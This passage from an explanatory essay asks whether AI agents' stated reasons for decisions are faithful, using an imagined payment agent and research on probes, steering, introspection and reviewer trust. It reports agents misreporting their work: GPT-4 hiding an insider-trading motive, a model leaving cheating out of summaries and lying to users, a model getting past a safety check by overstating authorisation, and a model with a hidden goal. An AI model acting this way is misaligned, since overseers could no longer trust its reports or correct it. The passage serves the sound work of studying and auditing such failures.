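The models could also call a tool that did nothing. When the tool was described as clearing built-up strain and restoring a neutral state, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average right after they used it, although the task was still impossible. When the description was neutral, the ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57 points, depending on the model. When the models were told to ignore such wording, the effect persisted in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

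The ratings may have been inaccurate. Alternatively, the description may have changed something inside the models, and they reported that change correctly, as a placebo can reduce the pain a patient reports. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

Szeider did not test reports of uncertainty but suggests testing them the same way. A company could give its payment agent a tool called "supplier assurance check" that returns no information. If the agent reports higher confidence after using the tool, the company should not use a confidence field to decide which payments a person reviews.

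### Asking the model what would change its decision

An auditor can also ask the agent what change would have made it decide differently, and then test that change. Mayne and colleagues found large weaknesses in such answers. They built small sets of cases with every combination of a few facts, such as 80 ages and 24 levels of education for predicting income. They then collected a model's prediction for each combination, so they could find the smallest change that would actually have altered its answer.

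When seven models were asked for any change that would alter the income prediction, their suggestions worked 97.1% of the time on average. When they were asked for the smallest such change, their suggestions worked only 36.3% of the time. Across all three sets of cases, the models found the exact smallest change in 2.9% of attempts when asked for any change and 14.9% when asked for the smallest.

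Changes that alter a decision can still be uninformative. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it described the largest house the data allowed. A payment agent that answered like this might say it would approve the payment if the supplier were a national utility, had banked at the same branch for thirty years and sent an invoice for 50 euros. That may be true, but it does not explain why the agent did not approve the payment of 8,400 euros.

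Weak arithmetic may explain some of these failures. When asked which of four cases was closest to the original, the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, but the other four were right only 58% to 72% of the time. The reasoning models also usually missed the smallest change, so arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. Unstable predictions are an unlikely explanation, because the one model the researchers checked mostly made the same predictions when they reworded the prompt. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble predicting their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from one model, they found no attempt to do so. When they told the model to try, its success rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

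*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could edit film reviews and short texts so that their own classification would change. The edits worked 12 points more often with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no such link with ability, but their models were all fairly large and they used a stricter test of whether an edit was the smallest that would work.

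The same study found that a more convincing explanation can be less faithful. When the researchers first asked the models to name the key reasons for a classification and then edit them, the edits more closely matched the passages people considered important but changed the models' own answers less often.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al.) provides the strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations. It tested whether reading an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

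The researchers gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, cases such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted that model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. These differences came from real data, unlike a planted cue, and the test does not depend on tricking the model.

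The paper measures the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An explanation that allowed perfect predictions would score 100%, and a misleading one would score below zero. All 18 models scored above zero, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, so for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

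Any sensible explanation might help a reader, even if its writer had no part in the decision. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Explanations from the original model did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

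Models' own explanations have a real but small advantage over those from other models. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. A model with no access to how the decision was made could therefore provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Likewise, a finance manager who knows the payment policy could write useful explanations for the agent's decisions without looking inside it.

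Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. Explanations were also much less useful for moral dilemmas like this one (an average gain of 6.0%) than for predicting diabetes (42.8%).

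#### Useful predictions from an incomplete account

These results are compatible with the omitted influences in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or 37 more approvals per 1,000 applicants. Someone who knew only the financial reasons could still predict most of the other decisions. Omitting an influence of that size from an explanation hardly reduces the accuracy of such predictions, but it matters a great deal to the applicants affected.

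The two can be far apart. In the earlier audit example, the agent parked 1,040 of the 10,000 payments, including all 500 with an unconfirmed new account. Someone who has not read any justifications could predict "approve" every time and be right about 8,960 payments, or 89.6%. A reader who learns from the justifications that the agent parks payments to unconfirmed new accounts, and predicts "approve" for the rest, would be right about 9,460, a normalised gain of 500 / 1,040, or 48%.

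The reader would still not know about the foreign-bank habit, which accounts for about 255 of the remaining errors. The reader also would not know what stopped the 8,400-euro payment, which had both an unconfirmed account and a bank abroad. A justification can therefore help the reader predict the decisions on most future payments and still give the wrong cause for this one.

The two kinds of evidence suit different purposes. A finance department can use the justifications to estimate how many payments will need a phone call next month, once it has checked that they predict decisions well. A supplier that asks why its payment was stopped needs evidence about that payment. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its measure as an average that may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

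### What changing the case cannot show

Changing one fact at a time can miss a real cause when two facts are each enough to produce the decision. Suppose an agent parks a payment if the new account is unconfirmed or if the bank is abroad. If both are true, changing only one of them leaves the payment parked, even though each is a reason for parking it.

| | Bank abroad | Domestic bank |
|---|---|---|
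| Account unconfirmed | park | park |
| Account confirmed | park | approve |

The 8,400-euro payment is in the top left cell. Neither adding the phone confirmation nor moving the account to a domestic bank releases it on its own. An auditor who tried each change separately would conclude that neither fact mattered and that the justification was false, although the missing call was enough to stop the payment. The auditor has to change both facts together to find the rule. With ten facts there are 45 pairs to try, and a decision may depend on three or more facts.

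The tests also cover only the facts that somebody thinks of changing. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest these facts and found influences that earlier researchers had not listed. But a justification may pass every test and still omit an influence that the model never suggested.

Nobody has the true explanation to compare a test result with. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) had to build substitute explanations as training data by finding the words that most influenced each prediction. A counterfactual test can show that a justification conflicts with the agent's behaviour. If it finds no conflict, several processes inside the model could still have produced the same decisions, and telling them apart requires probing or steering the model's internal activity.

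## Testing a justification by looking inside the model

A language model computes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone who runs the model can save the activations while the model decides on the 8,400-euro payment, but they are hard to interpret because no developer gave them a meaning.

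A *linear probe* is a small statistical model that predicts something from activations. If x is the list of activations at one point and w is a list of weights of the same length, the probe's prediction is

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on cases with known outcomes and then test the probe on other cases.

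*Steering* changes the activations during a run to see whether the output changes. Researchers average the activations over cases that ended in one decision, do the same for the other decision, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

They then replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and direction of the push.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (2, −1) before an approval and (−1, 0) before a park. The steering vector towards approval would be the difference, (3, −1). A probe with weights (1.5, 0.5) would give the average parked case an 18% probability of approval, and adding the vector once to that case's activations would raise the probability to 92%. We would still have to run the model with the vector added to find out whether it would approve.

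### Predicting a decision before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (April 2026) used both methods to test whether reasoning models decide before they reason. The decision was whether to call a tool. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on When2Call and a set drawn from BFCL. Both benchmarks include requests that none of the available tools can handle.

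The researchers let each model reason and answer normally and recorded whether it called a tool. They saved its activations at nine points, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. They then trained separate probes for each point and for layers throughout the model.

The probes were evaluated by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case that ended in a tool call than to a random case that did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before either model had written any reasoning, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROCs dropped, but they returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

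### Steering the decision and reading the excuse

The researchers then built steering vectors from activations that occurred before the reasoning began. For each model and benchmark, they tried to prevent a tool call in 100 new cases and to induce one in another 100. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
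| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It changed no decisions.

In one case a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume and that the user must want it changed, then set the volume to 100.

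Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the cases in which steering had induced a call. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented facts, default values or user wishes. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. These figures partly reflect the choice of cases, because the model had originally found no reason to call a tool in any of them and so had few good arguments for a call.

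The tool calls that steering prevented are more like a parked payment. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally called the search tool after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, it wrote almost three times as much reasoning, including that the city might need a state, and replied that the request was incomplete. Someone who read only that reply might think the model was being careful.

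Steering did not change every decision. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen away from looking up the weather in Quintana Roo, it wrote 3.57 times as much reasoning, mostly about whether the tool accepted states as locations, and then made the same tool call.

### Whether an early prediction means an early decision

A finance clerk who sees that the file contains no phone confirmation can predict "park" before the agent starts. The model's activations contain information about the file, so a probe may predict the decision from that information even if the model has not yet decided.

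*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) supports this concern. In six models, its probes predicted whether a task needed a tool before the model generated any text, with AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. The probes still scored above 0.9 where the model could not express this information in its output. A probe can therefore detect information that the model does not act on, and that information can hardly be the model's decision.

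One safeguard is to compare the probe with a predictor given only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for a model that could act or abstain. The text-only predictor scored 0.631. The probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.64 to 0.68, through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison, so some of their early scores may come from how predictable the requests were.

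A probe may also pick up the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. But with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. This problem matters more for the nearly perfect predictions that Esakkiraja's group made at the end than for those it made before the reasoning, when the tool call was still far off.

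#### What steering can prove

Adding the steering vector with α = 1 moves the average "no call" state to the average "call" state. Esakkiraja and colleagues used values of α up to 12, and up to 30 for GLM on BFCL. They also kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer. The steering may therefore have changed the reasoning or the final choice directly, rather than an earlier decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* acknowledges the same limitation in its own steering experiments, which had little success with the one reasoning model tested.

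Qwen was also easier to steer when it reasoned first. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Part of the effect probably passed through the reasoning text, which suggests that the text influenced the decision.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller disturbance. The researchers found pairs of programming requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", determined whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs and added the resulting vector once, at one layer and one token. Every held-out request of the "discuss" type then produced a call. In long simulated customer-support conversations, the same vector induced 70.0% of the calls it was meant to induce and prevented 36.7% of those it was meant to prevent.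 A random vector of the same size induced 0% and prevented 1.5%. This is better evidence that a direction in the activations controls a decision, but the model did not reason first, so the experiment doesn't show what reasoning adds.

Gong and colleagues also traced the tendency to call tools to the part of the prompt that showed the format of a tool call. With only that part present, the probability of a call was close to one for both kinds of request. A payment agent's prompt could create a similar default if, for example, it included a sample answer of "approve". The agent would probably not mention this in its justification.

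### When the reasoning changes the outcome

Several groups have tracked how a model's answer develops while it reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It used probes to predict the models' answers from their internal activations, stopped the models early and asked for an answer, and had another model judge whether the text so far revealed one. It called the reasoning *performative* if a probe could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cut reasoning off after each sentence to find where the answer settled, using only problems on which reasoning had helped. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used a similar method on school maths problems.

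In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent instead of a question-answering model. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it reasoned before each move.

| Study | Task | When the outcome could be read or had settled |
|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | whether to call a tool | readable before the reasoning |
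| Boppana and colleagues | mostly recall questions | readable from the start |
| Boppana and colleagues | graduate-level science | readable only gradually |
| Scalena and colleagues, Gemma 4 | maths, logic and science | settled after 13% to 23% of the reasoning |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | maths, logic and science | settled after 43% to 68% |
| Okcu and colleagues | next move on a grid | settled after about 49% |
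| *Why2Speak* | whether to act or abstain | readable only at the end |
| *The Last Word Often Wins* | school maths | built up step by step |

The table suggests that reasoning contributes little to the answer when a model can answer immediately, and more when the answer needs several steps. This also depends on the model, since Gemma 4 settled on its answers much earlier than gpt-oss-20b on the same benchmarks. None of these studies tested payments, but the 8,400-euro payment depends on one rule and a few facts, so a capable model might decide it immediately. Judging whether the supplier's e-mail is suspicious would probably depend more on the reasoning.

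Changing the reasoning text gives more direct evidence. Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, and the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the point where it settled, and in 95% when they came after. The later text often included doubts and rechecks that had almost no effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in answers where the probe showed a large change of belief, but they could not consistently show that these happened at the same moment as the change. An auditor who reads "wait, has anyone phoned the supplier?" in a trace therefore can't assume that the model was still undecided.

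The grid agent changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one. When Okcu and colleagues gave it reasoning from a different situation, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move the reasoning had originally led to, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had made in its actual situation. Steering its activations produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random change to them. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's navigation score in a driving task fell from 72.14% to 11.84% when its reasoning was replaced with false reasoning.

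These experiments show that reasoning text can control a decision, but they leave open whether each argument in it matters, because a model may copy only the conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished chain of reasoning tended to copy the stated answer instead of working through the steps.

### Comparing the stated method with the internal one

Probes and steering concern which decision a model makes. Researchers check an explanation of how it decided by looking for the *mechanism*, the organisation of activations and computations that produces the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a *circuit* as a network that describes such a mechanism, made up of the parts involved and the information passing between them.

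Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the results. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The answer was correct and the explanation plausible, but Claude had not used that method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do it separately.

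The payment agent could have the same problem. It may have learned from finance manuals how people justify parking a payment, and learned from other examples when to park one.

Claude's stated reasoning sometimes matched its internal computation. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it took the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and they found no trace of it. When a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to that answer.

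*NeuroFaith* (2025) proposes a more systematic comparison, which extracts the concepts a model names in its explanation and looks inside the model to measure whether each one affected the answer. For the parked payment, this could test whether the missing phone call mattered. But it would not show whether a foreign bank influenced the decision if the agent never mentioned it, because the method starts from the concepts in the explanation.

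A circuit can also reproduce a model's correct answers but not its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) tested circuits for a simple language task in GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller model. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the questions the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Such circuits are therefore worst at explaining the cases auditors usually investigate, where something went wrong.

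### Whether models can report their own states

A justification would be better evidence if the model had access to the process that produced its decision. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) provides some of the most relevant support for the idea that models can have this access. The models learned to give particular weights to the attributes of the options in a decision, and could then report those weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other decisions. A payment agent with the same ability could report how much weight it gave to the bank's country.

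The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It describes one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Researchers also test self-knowledge by *concept injection*, in which they add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes answered accurately. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models. The models often detected that something had happened but could not identify the concept, and guessed common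 words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such models may notice only that something is unusual, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the injection itself can make a model more likely to answer yes.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking the question. Under some prompts, the responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. Models may therefore have some access to the content of their states, but an auditor needs them to report it reliably. An agent that could tell only that something unusual had affected its decision would do little to explain the parked payment.

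*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decision and its report of that decision share internal computation. If the payment agent parked a payment because the bank was foreign, but based its written justification on the payment policy, the decision and the justification might share very little computation, even if the justification was convincing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe what interpretability research has found about them, so their descriptions can be only as reliable as those findings.

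### Adding internal evidence to a decision record

A company that runs its own open-weight model could add two probe predictions to each decision record, one made before the reasoning and one after it. For the parked payment, these might be "approve, 0.93" and "park, 0.98". The change would mark the payment as one to investigate, though it would not explain why the prediction changed. The company could also have a person review any payment that the agent approved when the first prediction was "park".

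Probes need little computation or storage. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that training one takes seconds on an ordinary processor, and the model computes the activations anyway. If a layer has 2,560 two-byte activations per token, storing them for one token takes about 5 kilobytes, so storing one token for each of 10,000 decisions would take about 51 megabytes. An auditor could later use the stored activations to train a probe for a question nobody had thought of when the decisions were made.

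Tracing circuits takes far more work. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation. A supplier's file is much longer than such a prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also describes full circuit tracing as too resource-intensive to apply easily to long reasoning.

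If the model is closed, the company usually receives only text, so it would depend on the provider to run these tests. It can still change the bank's country in the file and run the agent again, which is also a simpler test of the foreign-bank habit. Steering is more useful when the clues are hard to remove, for example when the supplier's name, language and date format all suggest another country.

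The company would have to validate a probe on its own payments and repeat the work whenever it changed the model, because a probe's accuracy can vary with the task and the model. Scalena and colleagues used probes to detect the point where a model's answer settles. Their probe for Qwen3-14B placed that point too early in 2% of competition maths traces, but in up to 21% of traces on other tasks. Their probe for Gemma 4 failed to detect the point in 25% of the maths traces.

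A stronger check is to give a copy of the agent a known fault, such as parking every payment to a foreign bank, and see whether the method finds it. Anthropic describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's activations.

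## Justifications written for a reader, and readers who trust them

Few companies will run probes on their payment agent. At most companies, someone in finance will read the justification for a parked payment and decide whether to release the 8,400 euros. A model can learn to write justifications that satisfy that reader without learning to report what produced its decision.

### How a justification comes to suit its reader

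A model can produce a convincing justification just by imitating the ones people write, as Claude apparently did when it explained how it had added numbers. Accountants often write that nobody had confirmed an account, and seldom that they distrust foreign banks, so a model that has learned from their writing can give the usual reason regardless of what made it output "park".

Later training can strengthen the habit. Developers show pairs of answers to graders, who may be people or other models, and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. The graders see the file and the text but not the cause. Suppose the agent with the foreign-bank habit explains half its decisions by the foreign bank and half by the missing phone call, and graders prefer the phone call 90% of the time. A standard model of preferences gives each text a score r such that

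P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

so a 90% preference means a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. In the ideal case, a common form of training multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where a smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour. With β = 1, the faithful sentence falls from 50% of justifications to 10%. With β = 0.5, it falls to about 1%. If the graders compared only the justifications, the agent may go on parking every payment to a foreign bank.

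These numbers are invented, but people seem to prefer explanations for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people whether an explanation helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, the model that had given the answers. They said yes for 83.0% of the explanations that argued the answer was correct, although a different model had written those afterwards and had to guess how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. A developer who used such ratings as a training reward would be rewarding those guesses over the actual reasoning traces.

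In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of training as an explanation for unfaithful reasoning, but do not measure its effect. They call such reasoning *behavioural deception*, which covers misleading output without any aim behind it. They reserve *strategic deception* for cases with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading somebody as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that purpose.

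Either kind can take three forms. An agent could justify approving the 8,400 euros by writing that finance had confirmed the account, which is false. It could leave out the change of bank details. Or it could write only that the invoice matches the purchase order, which is true but would reassure a reader who should be worried. Software can check the false statement against the file, but the other two forms are harder to catch, and researchers test for them less. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all tested for false statements, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on true statements that mislead.

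### Reports that hide what the agent did

The best-known example of an agent concealing the reason for a decision dates from 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a firm under financial pressure. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it received a tip about a coming merger. It often traded on the tip and then gave its manager another reason, such as market trends. The manager would have seen a plausible justification and no sign of the tip. Because the researchers designed the situation to encourage insider trading, the experiment showed that such reports were possible but did not establish that they were common.

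Newer models still make false reports, though the rates vary widely. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took actions that users had not approved and lied to them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The trade news site Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that the same model often left cheating out of its summaries for users, even when it had called the behavior cheating in its reasoning. This resembles the trading case, where the reason given to the reader also differed from the one in the trace.

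Anthropic's results are mixed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's analysis of Anthropic's system card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports fewer false claims of finished tasks than from previous models. But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to make knowingly false statements when the harm seemed low. In rare cases it got around a safety check by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Those outputs were not payment decisions, but a payment agent that did this might write that finance had approved the new account.

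### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A reviewer could still catch a bad decision if the justification made the decision's faults easier to see. Experiments on this have had conflicting results, partly because they differed in what reviewers could check.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife research. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the third saw only a language model's explanation. The researchers report how often each group accepted an answer and how often it judged correctly. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, those averages imply

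share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6.

| Reviewers saw | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because those who read explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. That would hardly reassure a finance department, since a wrongly released payment costs far more than a delayed one. Reading explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, even though some explanations stated that the answer was wrong.

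To test people who could not check an AI's answers, Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates eight hard science and maths problems, four of which the AI had answered wrongly. People shown no explanation accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones, while those shown an explanation arguing for the AI's answer accepted 58.0% and 74.0%. Each group had only 25 people, or about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between 54.2% and 58.0% is about 7 points. The explanations did not help people reject wrong answers, but the evidence that they led people to accept more of them is weak.

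The best evidence for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI advice that was wrong on four. On those four, people who saw only the AI's answer chose correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its explanation. Overall accuracy was 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them. But on visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy. In a test with 27 people, they made participants more confident but no more accurate.

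A reader can find the faulty step in an argument about a logic question because the question contains everything needed to check it. A finance manager with the supplier's file open is closer to that position. One who sees only a one-sentence justification and two buttons is more like the people in Irons's explanation group, who had no article to check.

Readers can accept wrong advice even when they have a source to look at. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied doctors who received AI advice that conflicted with their own answers. When they judged that a cited source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The doctors themselves judged which sources were supportive, so the citations may not have caused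 the whole difference. Still, an evidence pointer to a real entry in the supplier's file could reassure a reviewer about a payment that should not go out.

How much reviewers say they trust a model is a poor guide to whether its reasoning is sound. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed.

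### How often people approve what an agent asks

Many agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would stop a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

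Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session.

With a catch rate this low, parking payments would not be worthwhile. Under the costs assumed earlier, parking is most useful when approving and aborting would each cost about 382 euros. At that point, if the reviewer releases a share m of fraudulent payments, parking costs 80 + 382 × m euros. This is cheaper only if m is below 0.79, which means the reviewer must catch more than 21% of the fraud. With a catch rate of 13.6%, parking costs 410 euros and is never the cheapest choice. A clerk who phones the supplier should do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, which is a good reason to require a record of the call and not just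 a click.

People look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. When people decided on every action, they approved these actions 40.3% of the time. They approved 88% of the unrequested phone calls to an airport but 21% of the unrequested public posts about their travels.

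A second group in the study decided only on the actions that a model had escalated. The model escalated all seven, and people approved them 46.1% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time. This figure covers only the actions that their rules required the agent to ask about, so it does not prove that writing rules makes people more lenient.

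The content of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. A request such as "Approve transfer 20931?" would have the same flaw. High approval rates can also be misleading. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners may approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, without trusting the agent more. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

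### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists studied unfaithful explanations long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about a situation often guessed the same reasons that participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using shared ideas about what causes it. Similarly, Mayne's group found that an explanation borrowed from another language model was nearly as useful for prediction as the model's own.

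The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this too pessimistic. They argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they work on a problem, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something.

In *choice-blindness* experiments, people defend choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in no more than 13% of these trials. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as its earrings.

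Having to give reasons can still improve a decision. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that this helps most when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend their position. Analysing reasons can also make judgements worse. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams.

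This would favour asking a payment agent to write its justification before its decision, without telling it which answer the finance team wants. But accountability works on people partly because they remember the decision and expect to face the audience later, whereas the agent's run ends when it has written its output. Telling the agent to "be ready to defend this to an auditor" changes its prompt, and only a test can show whether that improves its decisions.

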